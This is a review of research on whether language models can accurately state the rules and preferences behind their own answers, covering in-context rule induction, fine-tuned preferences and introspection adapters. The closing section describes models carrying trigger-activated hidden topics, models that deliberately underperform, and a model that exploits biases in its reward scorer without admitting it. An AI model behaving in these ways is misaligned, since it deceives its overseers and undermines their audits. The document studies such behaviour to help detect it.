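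Errors in expressing the planted values are also unlikely to be random. In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe how language models writing texts from assigned facts tend to replace unusual combinations with typical ones. For example, a model told that a person has a high income and spends little may write about someone who spends freely. Discarding the faulty texts would remove the rare cases needed to tell a rule from a stereotype. Cheng and colleagues instead keep the assigned facts, extract the values from each text with a separate program, and return the text for correction with a list of mismatches. Models with 70 billion parameters ended up expressing more than 96% of the assigned combinations correctly.

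## Rules learned from examples in the prompt

The explanations in the previous section came from separate programs, but a language model can state a rule itself. Researchers can write a rule, use it to label some cases and put the labelled cases in a prompt. They then ask the model to label a new case and state the rule, which it has to learn in context.

### Where the design came from

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, introduced ArticulateRules, a dataset with 29 kinds of rule about short strings of words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". To check whether a model that classified well was using the intended rule, they also tested it on altered strings, for instance by misspelling "receive" or moving "fire" from second place to last. Even a perfect score on these tests leaves some doubt, because a model could be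 using the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" and never be shown a string with the invented word. Sherburn and colleagues accepted any stated rule that described the model's behaviour on a wide range of ordinary and altered strings, even if it was not the rule that had produced the labels.

On the three kinds of rule that each model classified best, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, while GPT-3 did so 7% of the time and the smaller Curie 1%. GPT-3 also classified about 90% of the altered strings correctly for its three kinds of rule, so its failure to state them suggests a verbalization gap. Curie did worse on the altered strings and may have been using other rules.

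*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used lists of numbers. One of its rules turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. After five examples with three-number lists, Claude 3.5 gave the right output for a new list 79% of the time but the right rule only 44% of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that models seldom rely on a correct rule, and proposed that they instead use "neighbor-based" reasoning, working from the examples most similar to the new case.

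The two percentages are hard to compare because a stated rule has to be right for every list, while a prediction has to be right for only one. When A and B are equal, the wrong rule [A+C, A+C, C] gives the right output. Li and colleagues tried to show that the tasks were equally hard by corrupting one of three examples, which lowered accuracy on both by roughly similar proportions (66% to 81%). This makes lucky guessing an unlikely explanation, but the two tasks are still scored by different standards. A fairer comparison would apply the stated rule to the same new cases that the model labels directly.

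### Stated rules against direct predictions

Liu and colleagues made this comparison using cases with seven or eight attributes, called x1, x2 and so on, each of which is low, medium or high. Each case is labeled HELP or HURT. In one of their examples, a case is HELP exactly when x1, x2 and x4 are all low or medium, and the other attributes have no effect. They used 48 rules, 16 in each of three forms. In an AND rule, every condition must hold. In an OR rule, one is enough. In an "m-of-K" rule, at least two of three conditions, or at least three of four, must hold.

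Each prompt contained 100 or 200 cases, half of them labelled HELP. Among rules of the same form, only the true one fitted 47 of the 48 sets of 100 examples, and one other rule also fitted the remaining set. Only the true rule fitted each set of 200. The median number of examples needed to single out the true rule was between 14 and 52, depending on its form and size. Ambiguity in the examples therefore can't explain a wrong statement.

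Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B. In one request, the model labelled a new case with a single word. In another, it wrote the rule as a list of attributes with their allowed levels. The researchers then ran this rule on the same new cases, half of which were HELP, so guessing would score 0.50. The table gives the range across the four models.

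| Form of rule | Accuracy of direct labels | Accuracy of the stated rule | Attributes named, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.72–0.83 | 0.52–0.63 | 7.2–7.5 |
| OR | 0.69–0.80 | 0.50–0.51 | 6.9–7.5 |
| m-of-K | 0.67–0.73 | 0.51–0.53 | 6.6–7.5 |

No model ever listed exactly the relevant attributes. The models listed nearly every attribute, although the prompt's instructions were to include only those that mattered. Llama listed an average of 7.50 attributes for OR rules. Half the cases had seven attributes and half had eight, so 7.50 was the highest possible average, and Llama must have listed every attribute in every OR case.

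Long lists of attributes largely explain why the stated rules scored near chance. Suppose a model lists all seven attributes in an OR rule and allows two of the three levels for each. A case is then HURT only if all seven attributes have the excluded level, which happens in one of 3⁷ (2,187) cases. The rule therefore labels nearly every case HELP and is right about half the time. In an AND rule, an extra attribute has no effect if the model allows all three of its levels. This is presumably how Qwen stated 6% of the AND rules in a form equivalent to the true rule, even though it never listed exactly the right attributes.

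Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods case by case. The stated rule gave the wrong label for 32% to 39% of the cases that the model had labelled correctly on its own. For Qwen, switching to the stated rule lost 84 correct answers and gained 18. Random guessing would get half of the correctly labelled cases wrong, so the stated rules contain some information, but they can't account for the predictions.

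The models' predictions must draw on something in the examples that the stated rules leave out, because applying a rule carelessly would not normally raise its accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80. The models could also apply a rule fairly well when Liu and colleagues gave them the true one, with accuracies between 0.80 and 0.99 for AND rules in the compact list format. Mistral was weaker with OR rules. It scored 0.64 from the compact list, less than the 0.69 it had reached from examples alone, but 0.93 when the same rules were in plain English.

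Giving the models hints about the rule helped only in some cases. When Liu and colleagues named the relevant attributes, the models recovered between 19% and 84% of the AND rules but none of the others. Giving both the attributes and their allowed levels raised recovery to between 81% and 100% for AND and OR rules, but for those forms the hint was the complete rule, so the models only had to copy it. Liu and colleagues then added one wrong level to each attribute in the hint. Exact recovery fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and rule form (in the twelfth it was already zero). For Mistral on OR rules, it fell from 100% to 16%. The models were probably copying the hint without checking it against the labelled examples, which contradicted it. Asking for a chain of thought, or for a critique and a corrected rule, gave no consistent improvement.

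### Teaching a model to state the rule

Liu and colleagues next fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 3,000 m-of-K rules. They trained one version only to write the rule from the examples, and another to label new cases as well. They tested both on rules with new combinations of attributes, and on AND and OR rules, which neither version had seen in training.

| Training | m-of-K: labels | m-of-K: exact rule | AND: labels | AND: exact rule | OR: labels | OR: exact rule |
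|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Stating only | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Stating and predicting | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

After training on statements alone, the model stated 96% of the m-of-K rules exactly but labelled new cases at chance level. A grader who checked only the statements would pass both this model and the pendulum model, which based its answers on mass but stated length as the reason.

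If a model worked out the rule once and used it for both tasks, learning to state the rule should have improved its labels too. The untrained models could predict labels without being able to state the rule, and the model trained on statements learned to state the rule but still couldn't predict labels, which suggests the two abilities are separate. The evidence from the trained model is weaker than it looks, because a model that always gives the same label also scores 0.50 on balanced cases. Training only on lists of attributes may have damaged the trained model's ability to answer HELP or HURT, regardless of what it knew about the rule.

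The joint training doesn't settle the question either, because one mechanism serving both tasks and two mechanisms learned side by side could produce the same scores. Liu and colleagues also didn't train a version on prediction alone, so it is unclear whether learning to state rules contributed anything to the 0.98. The few rules that the jointly trained model states incorrectly would make a better test. If its labels follow the incorrect rule in cases where the true rule would give a different label, the statement and the labels probably have a common source.

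In *MIRAGE*, asking for a chain of thought on the number lists raised the share of correct rules slightly, from 46% to 50%, but lowered the share of correct outputs from 76% to 57%. The gap narrowed mainly because the outputs got worse. One would expect this if the model had replaced a fairly good unstated method with a worse explicit one.

### Familiar datasets and the memorization probe

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two public datasets. One, MONK-1, is an artificial problem whose known rule involves three attributes. Direct labels were right 65% to 81% of the time, and stated rules were right 48% to 52% of the time. Three of the models named more than three attributes on average, but Llama named 1.8. Part of the rule is that two attributes have the same value, which a list of allowed levels for each attribute can't express. If the models had to answer in that format, none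 could have stated the rule exactly.

The Mushroom dataset describes real mushrooms as edible or poisonous and has no official rule. The models' direct labels were right 73% to 96% of the time, compared with 46% to 67% for the rules they stated. The models named between 4.4 and 13.4 attributes on average, while a documented reference rule uses four. Because there is no unique rule, naming more attributes is not clearly a mistake. Both datasets have also been public for decades, so a model may have memorized some of the labels in training.

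Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested for this kind of memory by removing every row of one class from the examples in the prompt and asking the model to label those rows. With the iris data, for example, the model would see labeled flowers from two of the three species and have to label flowers from the third. A method that learns only from the prompt cannot give a label it has never seen, so it scores zero against the original labels, as eight standard methods did. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for the iris and breast-cancer data, and recovered many of them for the wine and banknote data, even though the files had only numbers for column names.

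Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped all four datasets from their main analysis. Their pool of 19 did not include MONK-1 or Mushroom, so the probe provides no direct evidence about Liu and colleagues' results. A high score shows that the model already knew the data, but a score of zero does not rule this out, because a model that knows the data might still follow the labels in the prompt.

### Points on a plane

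Newly generated data avoid this problem. Garnelo and Czarnecki made 20 tasks in which each case is a point with two coordinates and the classes form shapes such as circles, spirals or checkerboards. They gave 60 labelled points to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to label the 400 points of a regular grid. They repeated this ten times with the grid points in different orders, took the majority answer for each point and compared the resulting map with those of 252 standard classifiers.

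A Gaussian process, a method in which nearby examples have more influence than distant ones, matched Claude's answers most closely, agreeing on 91.6% of the grid. Copying the label of the nearest example matched on 91.0%. The best matches for a second model, Qwen3 235B, were also methods based on distance. This fits Li and colleagues' idea that models reason from neighbours, but it is far from proving it, because most reasonable methods will agree where classes are well separated, whatever they do internally. The resemblance was also much weaker on tables with more columns, where the closest of the 252 classifiers agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of cases. One could test the idea more directly by changing the label of one example in the prompt and checking whether only the answers near it change.

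In a separate experiment on the same 20 tasks, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave the model 160 labelled points and asked it, in one reply, to label 40 new points, explain the rule it had used, and write that rule as a line of code. They plotted the coded rule and judged by eye whether the labels and the rule fitted the true shape.

| Labels fit the data | Stated rule fits the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
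| yes | yes | 6 |
| yes | no | 4 |
| no | no | 10 |

The explanation was wrong about the data in 14 tasks, but only the four in the middle row are good evidence of a verbalization gap. In the other ten, the model did not learn the shape, and it may or may not have described its own poor method accurately. Garnelo and Czarnecki could have checked this by running each coded rule on the 40 new points and counting how often its label matched the model's, but they used the code only to draw the boundaries.

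The 91.6% can't fill this gap because it comes from replies that contained no explanation. The model may also have used different methods in the two experiments. Copying the label of the nearest of the 160 examples should reproduce most of these shapes reasonably well, yet in half of the tasks the model's labels didn't fit. Asking for labels, an explanation and code together may have changed how it predicted.

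Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, looked at curves instead of classes. They gave models a few points from an unknown function and asked for its value at other places, one per request. The separate answers often formed a clear shape, such as a rising line. In other requests, the model saw the same points and had to describe the pattern, choose one of seven labels and give its confidence. In some trials, the predicted values rose steadily but the model chose "unclear". In another, it chose "linear decreasing" for a pattern that was visibly increasing.

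Lei and Cooper conclude that describing a shape is often more fragile than completing it. They show selected trials, some with correct labels, and give no overall rate, so we can't tell how common the mismatch is. The answer "unclear" is defensible, because many curves fit a handful of points and the model was describing the data it had seen, not the values it later predicted. The answer "decreasing" is wrong whether it describes the data or the predictions.

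### When a wrong rule is not a gap

The same ambiguity affects most of these experiments. ArticulateRules, *MIRAGE* and Liu and colleagues all asked for the rule behind the examples, not the reason behind the model's own answer. A wrong reply therefore shows a verbalization gap only if the model's answers can be shown to follow something other than the stated rule. Liu and colleagues met part of this condition by showing that the models' labels were clearly better than the rules the models stated, but they did not establish which attributes the labels depended on.

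This matters for the long lists of attributes, which may be more faithful than they look. Suppose the rule is that a case is HELP when x1, x2 and x4 are all low or medium, and a model copies the label of the most similar example. The new case is low on everything except x4, which is medium. Example A, labeled HELP, is low on everything. Example B, labeled HURT, is low on everything except x4 and x6, which are high. The new case differs from A in one attribute and from B in two, so the model answers HELP.

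Raising x6 to high makes the new case differ from A in two attributes and from B in only one, so the model answers HURT. The correct label is still HELP, because x6 has no part in the rule. For this model, x6 and the other irrelevant attributes are used features, since any of them can decide which example is nearest. If the model said its answer depended on all seven attributes, it would be describing its own behavior correctly but not the rule behind the data. Liu and colleagues varied the hints in the prompt, not the attributes of the new case. Changing those attributes one at a time, with the examples held fixed, would show whether their models behave this way.

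In *MATHEMAGIC* (2025), the rule a model stated and the answer it gave mostly agreed, even when both were wrong. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues changed the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making "+" mean multiplication or adding a constant to every result. The models saw up to 512 worked examples and reasoned step by step before answering a new problem. With 512 examples, the reasoning model GPT-5 answered 87.7% of the problems correctly, and Qwen2.5 72B answered 51.3% correctly.

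Some of the answers marked wrong came from other rules that also fitted the examples. If the only example is 2 + 3 = 6, "+" may mean multiplication, or it may mean adding 1 to the ordinary sum, so the answer to 4 + 5 could be 20 or 10. To find such cases, O'Brien and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, turn each explanation into a short program, which they ran on all the examples and the new problem. Counting an answer as correct when its program fitted all of these raised GPT-5's accuracy by 59 points when it had seen one example. With 16 or more examples, it made almost no difference.

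The programs also show how well the explanations matched the answers. For GPT-5 and Qwen2.5 72B, the program gave the same answer as the model in 92% to 99% of the cases checked. When GPT-5 still answered wrongly after 512 examples, O'Brien and colleagues found that it had applied its own stated rule correctly 99.2% of the time and had never identified the true rule. These errors came from working out the wrong rule, and GPT-5's statements seem to faithfully describe the rule it used.

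The contrast with Liu and colleagues is probably due in large part to O'Brien and colleagues' model writing its reasoning first, so that it could use it to compute the answer, while Liu and colleagues' model labelled cases and stated the rule in separate requests. The check on the arithmetic explanations is also easier to pass, because it compares an explanation with a single answer. Some explanations gave only an analogy with a nearby example and no clear rule, and O'Brien and colleagues counted a program for one of these as faithful if it reproduced the answer.

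### Tests on newer models

Most of these results come from models that are old by the standards of late 2026. ArticulateRules tested GPT-3 and GPT-4, and *MIRAGE* tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The four models that Liu and colleagues compared lack the training for long reasoning that current models have, and their fine-tuning result comes from a model with only 7 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 is newer, but Garnelo and Czarnecki gave it no tools and a single reply per request. A current model that can reason at length or run code might search the possible rules much as Liu and colleagues did when they checked their examples. Its predictions and its stated rule could then both come from that search.

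Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, in a text game. A warrior must choose a weapon to defeat a guardian, and a hidden rule links the weapon to the guardian's class and role. In one version, the class sets the weapon's size and the role sets its color. The model reads accounts of earlier fights that contain enough information to recover the rule, then has to buy the right weapon and win. On average, people beat the best model by 13% on succeeding efficiently and by 30% on stating the rule. The wider gap on stating the rule agrees with the older studies, although the two scores measure different things and only seven people took part. Zheng and colleagues also warn that some successes may come from cues in the context rather than from the rule.

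*ICLWorld* (2026) shows the reverse pattern. It tests agents on computer and robot tasks that they can rarely complete without knowing a particular rule. Before acting, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the rule on the computer tasks and 98.0% on the robot tasks, but it succeeded in only 57.7% and 19.6% of the matching runs. Even one of the strongest current models, then, doesn't always follow a rule it knows. These failures don't show that the model acted on a different rule, because picking a rule from a list is easier than writing it out, and a robot task can fail for many reasons after the agent has understood the rule.

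*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports closer agreement. On two benchmarks that combine images and text, the models that stated more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. But more capable models tend to do better at both tasks, so a correlation across models doesn't show that any one of them uses its stated rule to answer. For example, Qwen had the most accurate labels and stated rules of Liu and colleagues' models on AND rules, but its stated rules contradicted a third of its correct labels overall. No published study seems to have compared stated rules with answers case by case for a late-2026 reasoning model.

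## Rules instilled by fine-tuning

A model might not follow the rule used to label the examples it is given. Fine-tuning gives a stronger reference for judging the model's stated rule because researchers can check whether it does. They train the model on many cases labelled by the rule, which changes its weights, and then test it on new cases. If its answers follow the rule only after training, researchers know that the rule describes the model's answers as well as the data, and they can compare the rule the model states with the one its answers follow.

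Fine-tuning also removes the examples from the prompt. The models in the previous section still had the labelled cases in the prompt when they stated the rule, so they could have worked it out from those cases at that point. A fine-tuned model must rely on its changed weights or guess.

### Functions learned from single pairs

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues found in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) that a model can learn a function from scattered inputs and outputs and then define it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 19 arithmetic functions, such as x + 14 and x mod 2, each with a meaningless six-letter name. A typical training example gave one function's output for one number between −99 and 98, and no example contained a definition. When asked what a named function computes, the model could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple functions, but it struggled with more complex ones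 that both multiply and add.

Some of these answers could be right by luck, because a model may write "x + 14" fairly often whatever it has learned. As a baseline, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model gave each definition when asked about a different function's name. A model that always gave the same one of the 19 definitions would be right 1 time in 19.

The same model did worse when given up to 200 examples in its prompt and no chance to reason in writing. Treutlein and colleagues infer that the fine-tuned model had learned the function during training, rather than recalling its training examples and solving the problem when asked. In another task, the model saw only the distances from a disguised city, such as "City 50337", to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. It named the right city 56% of the time across five disguised cities.

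The results were much weaker when the rule had no name. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of two functions, for instance x − 1 and 3x. Each training example showed three input-output pairs from one function, without indicating which. The models reproduced the mixture almost perfectly, but when they had to identify the two functions in a multiple-choice question, they did poorly, though better than the baseline. This is a verbalization gap, since the models' outputs show that they had learned both functions.

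Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. On three, GPT-4 had learned the training task no better than GPT-3.5 had, so it did better because it was better at applying what it had learned to new questions, including questions about the rule itself.

### Random preferences

The functions were mostly familiar ones, and a definition is either right or wrong. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used rules that nobody could guess and that allow degrees of accuracy. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differ in five attributes, and each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker picks the option with the higher score:

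score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Here ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to the attribute's range. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. The training data never included the weights, and the models could not guess them from common sense. For example, Macbeth is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

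A model may learn such weights imperfectly, so the researchers also had to find out which weights it was using. They had each model make 50 new choices for every decision-maker and fitted a logistic regression:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅)), where dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The difference dᵢ is how far option A exceeds option B on attribute i, as a share of the attribute's range. The regression estimates the weights wᵢ that best account for the choices. If more floor area makes the model less likely to pick a condo, floor area gets a negative weight.

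The following invented example has three attributes instead of five. Here the regression determines only the relative sizes of the weights, so the largest estimate is set to 100.

| Attribute and range | Condo A | Condo B | Difference dᵢ | Instilled weight | Estimated weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area, 50–150 m² | 100 | 50 | +0.5 | −60 | −30 | +40 |
| Ceiling height, 2–4 m | 3.0 | 2.6 | +0.2 | +100 | +100 | +80 |
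| Street noise, 30–70 dB | 40 | 60 | −0.5 | +20 | −10 | −60 |
| Score of A minus score of B | | | | −20 | +10 | +66 |

The instilled weights give B the higher score, but the model chooses A because training has only partly overcome the ordinary preference for space and quiet. The reported weights also favour A, so the model's report appears correct for this pair. If condo A's floor area increases to 150 m² and nothing else changes, the estimated difference in score falls to −5 and the model switches to B. The reported weights give a difference of +86 and predict no switch, because the reported weight for floor area has the wrong sign.

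In this example, the instilled and estimated weights have a correlation of r = .93, on a scale from −1 to 1. The reported weights have a correlation of .61 with the estimated weights but only .28 with the instilled ones. A grader who compared the report with the instilled weights would underrate how well it describes the model.

To get the reports, Plunkett and colleagues showed the model two options and asked how heavily it weighted each attribute, but told it not to give its choice. They averaged ten reports for each decision-maker. Every request was separate, so the model could not infer its weights from choices it had just made.

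| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled and estimated | .84 | .87 |
| Estimated and reported | .54 | .50 |
| Estimated, and reported by the model before any fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| Estimated and reported, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

The third row rules out common sense as the main source of the reports. If the fine-tuned models were just guessing what people like in a condo, the original models could have guessed about as well.

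Plunkett and colleagues describe the reports as detailed and quantitative, but the correlations alone don't establish that the models can report the sizes of their weights, not just the directions. If the weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that reported only directions, as +100 or −100, would reach r = .87 with every direction right and .54 with about 81% right. But the reports are probably somewhat more accurate than they look, because 50 choices give only a noisy estimate of five weights.

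### Practice in reporting

The last row of the table comes from a second round of fine-tuning. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on accurate reports for 50 of the decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. Each test therefore covered weights that the models had not seen correctly reported. For comparison, the best correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

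The improvement might mean that the models had gained better access to their weights. It might also mean that they had learned to stop giving conventional answers, since the example reports contained random weights that often went against common sense. In the condo example, dropping the conventional answers about space and quiet would alone improve the report.

A third experiment makes it less likely that this second explanation accounts for the whole effect. Plunkett and colleagues made up 100 new decision-makers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and did not train the models on their choices, so the models had to rely on preferences they already attributed to such characters. Training the models to report the instilled weights raised the correlation between used and reported weights from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The benefit therefore extends to preferences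 that fine-tuning did not instil.

However, these native preferences are a weaker test of self-knowledge. A model's idea of what Jean Valjean would like could guide both its choices and its reports, and another model with the same idea might report the weights just as well. Plunkett and colleagues did not make that comparison. All the preferences also involve choices between two options with listed attributes, so the experiment does not show whether the practice would help with other kinds of decision.

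### Tasks that models learned but could not explain

In a February 2026 post, *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Ryd reports much less success. Ryd fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, on four tasks. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. One task was to sort four to eight numbers in increasing order, and another was to find the best move in a chess puzzle.

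The third task, Hot Square Capture, was a game invented for the study. Two players have one piece each on a four-by-four board and move one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. A piece can capture only if it starts from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern.

The fourth task was a lookup in two tables. Suppose the first table gives α the number 9 and β the number 4, and the second pairs 5 with green and 13 with red. For the pair α and β, the right answer is green, because 9 − 4 = 5. The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model has to learn it from the training examples. The program creates new tables for every example, so memorizing colors doesn't help. A model that is reliably right on new tables must be working out the difference in some form. If its explanation leaves out the subtraction, it is harder to argue that the model solved the task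 another way than it would be for a chess move.

Ryd asked the models to justify each answer and, in a separate conversation, to explain the rules of every task except chess. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the correct rules, graded the replies. Accuracy rose on all four tasks during training, but the explanations of chess and Hot Square Capture did not improve. Ryd concludes that, with sorting as a partial exception, the models could not correctly explain their answers and invented wrong reasons. For example, one model claimed that the square between the two pieces had to be hot.

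Even the success with sorting may have been a guess. Increasing order is the first rule most people would think of, and the model could see the sorted list when it justified an answer. In an earlier version of the lookup task, the models had to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them, and after training they stated the rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time. Ryd later found that they had guessed addition about as often before training. Without that check, the experiment would have looked like evidence that models can explain a procedure they have learned. Plunkett and colleagues' test of the original models and Treutlein and colleagues' switched names are also checks against guessing.

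Ryd also trained both models on Hot Square Capture by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens whatever leads to reward. This time the models could reason freely in writing before each move. They learned to play well, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible, and neither could state the rules correctly afterwards. Llama began to give false rules, while gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know them. Ryd had expected legible reasoning to develop. One reader replied that the result is unsurprising, because writing "I know the rules" would not earn a model any more reward.

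### Objections to the study

Another reader objected that the two models were small and that neither had special training in reasoning. Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and was only half a year old. The reader withdrew the objection about reasoning and therefore found the results more surprising, but the objection about size still applies.

Ryd acknowledges that the training was narrow. The models learned to handle one kind of prompt and often did notably worse on slight variations. For instance, they had trouble inserting a new number into an already sorted list. Hot Square Capture has a related problem. The two pieces can stand in 16 × 15 arrangements with either player to move, which gives 480 positions. A model could memorize a good move for each position and would then have no rule about hot squares to state. The judge compared the explanations with the rules of the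 game, not with whatever the model had learned instead.

Fine-tuning also damaged the models' ability to explain anything. After long training on chess moves, they tended to answer questions about chess with more moves. Ryd mixed ordinary conversations into the training data to prevent this, but that helped only partly. Without those conversations, the models completely lost the ability to explain. Ryd accepts that in chess one can't tell whether a model fails to explain its move or has lost the ability to discuss chess. A control question, such as which piece stands on a given square, would help. If the model can't answer that either, its bad explanations are weak evidence about its self-knowledge.

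These problems weaken the results for chess and the board game more than those for the lookup task, where the subtraction is necessary and the changing tables prevent memorization.

### Why the results conflict

The most obvious difference between the studies is that Plunkett and colleagues asked for weights and Ryd asked for procedures. Weights are easier to report because the prompt lists the five attributes and implies that the decision is a matter of weighing them, so the model only has to fill in the numbers. A partly right report of the weights still yields a fair correlation, whereas an explanation of the lookup task that omits subtraction is wrong. But the functions in Treutlein and colleagues' study are also procedures, though short ones, and GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple ones without being given a structure to fill in, so the contrast between weights and procedures can't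 explain all of the difference in results.

Familiarity may also matter, though probably with the kind of statement rather than its specific content. GPT-3.5 also handled functions such as x + 883, which must be rare in its earlier training data, but people often write about adding a constant. Likewise, a preference for low ceilings is unusual, but people often describe their preferences. By contrast, hardly anyone has described converting symbols to numbers and subtracting them to get a color. A reader of Ryd's post suggested that a model can learn a behavior either as a trait of the character it plays, such as a liking for risk, or as mere pattern-matching, and that traits are easier to put into words. The reader called this a very rough intuition. It fits the results fairly well, but none of these experiments was designed to test it.

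Better evidence about scale comes from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), which repeated the preference experiment on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All five eventually learned the choices about equally well, with a correlation of roughly .9 between instilled and estimated weights. Only the largest began to report its new weights with any accuracy. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models had a clearly negative correlation with the weights they used. These reports did contain information about the weights but tended to reverse it, which is stranger than a failure to report. Atkinson and colleagues could not explain this result.

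Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b are both smaller than the one Qwen3 model that succeeded. They might well have failed at reporting preferences too, so their failure on the lookup task may have nothing to do with procedures. Size is only a rough comparison across model families, though, especially since gpt-oss-20b is a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word.

The length of training mattered as much as size. Atkinson and colleagues saved copies of a 32-billion-parameter model as it trained on choices alone:

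| Saved copy | Instilled and estimated weights | Estimated and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

A researcher who stopped at the first copy would have found a large verbalization gap, but the gap was small by the second copy, even though nobody had trained the model to report anything in between. In Google's Gemma-4 family, accurate reports again appeared only in the larger of two models, which has 31 billion parameters, but this delay did not recur. In some runs the choices and reports improved together, and in others the reports never became accurate.

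A possible reason is where in the network the training stores the preferences. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the fine-tuning from successive layers, the later copy of the model reacted five or six layers earlier than the first. They then took the 14-billion-parameter model, which had not reported its weights accurately, and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. This made its reports markedly more accurate, while training only the later layers did not. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put a preference into words can use it only if it is stored early enough.

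Scale and length of training are thus the best-supported explanations, mainly because Atkinson and colleagues varied them while keeping the task the same. Their results do not show that a larger model would have explained the subtraction. Testing this would require training the same models, at several sizes, on both the preferences and the lookup task, and asking for explanations throughout training.

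### Whether the report depends on the preference

An accurate report may have no direct connection to the preference it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that fine-tuning could instil a behavior and a true description of it separately. Training on Macbeth's choices might make a model choose small condos and separately make it write that Macbeth likes them. If something later changed the choices, the description could stay the same and become false. Morris and Plunkett, who both worked on *Self-Interpretability*, count that study among those open to this objection.

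In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly consider the study's controls against guessing from the prompt strong, but note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of the decision as it happens. This distinction matters little when testing the trained preferences, since stored knowledge can be accurate. It matters more in new situations, because training cannot store a true description for every case a model will meet.

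Atkinson and colleagues looked for a connection between choices and reports inside the models. They used adapters, which are small sets of added weights, to teach the early and late copies of the 32-billion-parameter model the preferences of one new character at a time. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late copy reported accurately. For each adapter, they separately estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of .34 in the accurate reporters and .08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

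Atkinson and colleagues then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. This is evidence that their choices and reports share some machinery, and therefore evidence against a complete bypass. However, the two groups' similarity scores overlap, and the researchers do not claim that the method can be used to determine whether an individual model's report is accurate.

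### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers have since trained models to describe themselves, which has worked better than just asking them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of versions of a model, each with a hidden topic. One version, for example, refers to professional basketball, but only if the user's message begins with a certain code. They trained a single adapter on 4,660 versions to make each one name its topic, then applied it to 100 versions with other topics. On a five-point scale of similarity to the true topic, the answers scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it, when the model was simply asked. The training was quite specific, since an adapter trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for summarizing news that a model had learned.

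Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a wider range of behaviors, including rules of choice such as always buying the cheapest home. With the adapter, Qwen3 models correctly described behaviors held out from the adapter's training 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without it, the rate stayed below 10% at every size tested. Like Atkinson and colleagues, they found that larger models did better, but here only with the adapter.

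The adapters can also make models report behaviors they don't have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to a model without the implanted behaviors, the model often described behaviors from the adapter's training data. In a test on models with other hidden faults, 15.8% of the descriptions wrongly claimed that the model was deliberately underperforming. For two models that did underperform deliberately, 33.0% of the descriptions made that claim. An auditor could use the difference as a warning sign but could not rely on a single statement.

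A model can also list its behaviors without giving the reason for them. One model that Shenoy and colleagues examined had learned 52 habits, all of which exploited biases in the program that scored its answers. It acknowledged 16 of them with the adapter, up from 2 without it, but it never stated that it was trying to get a high score.

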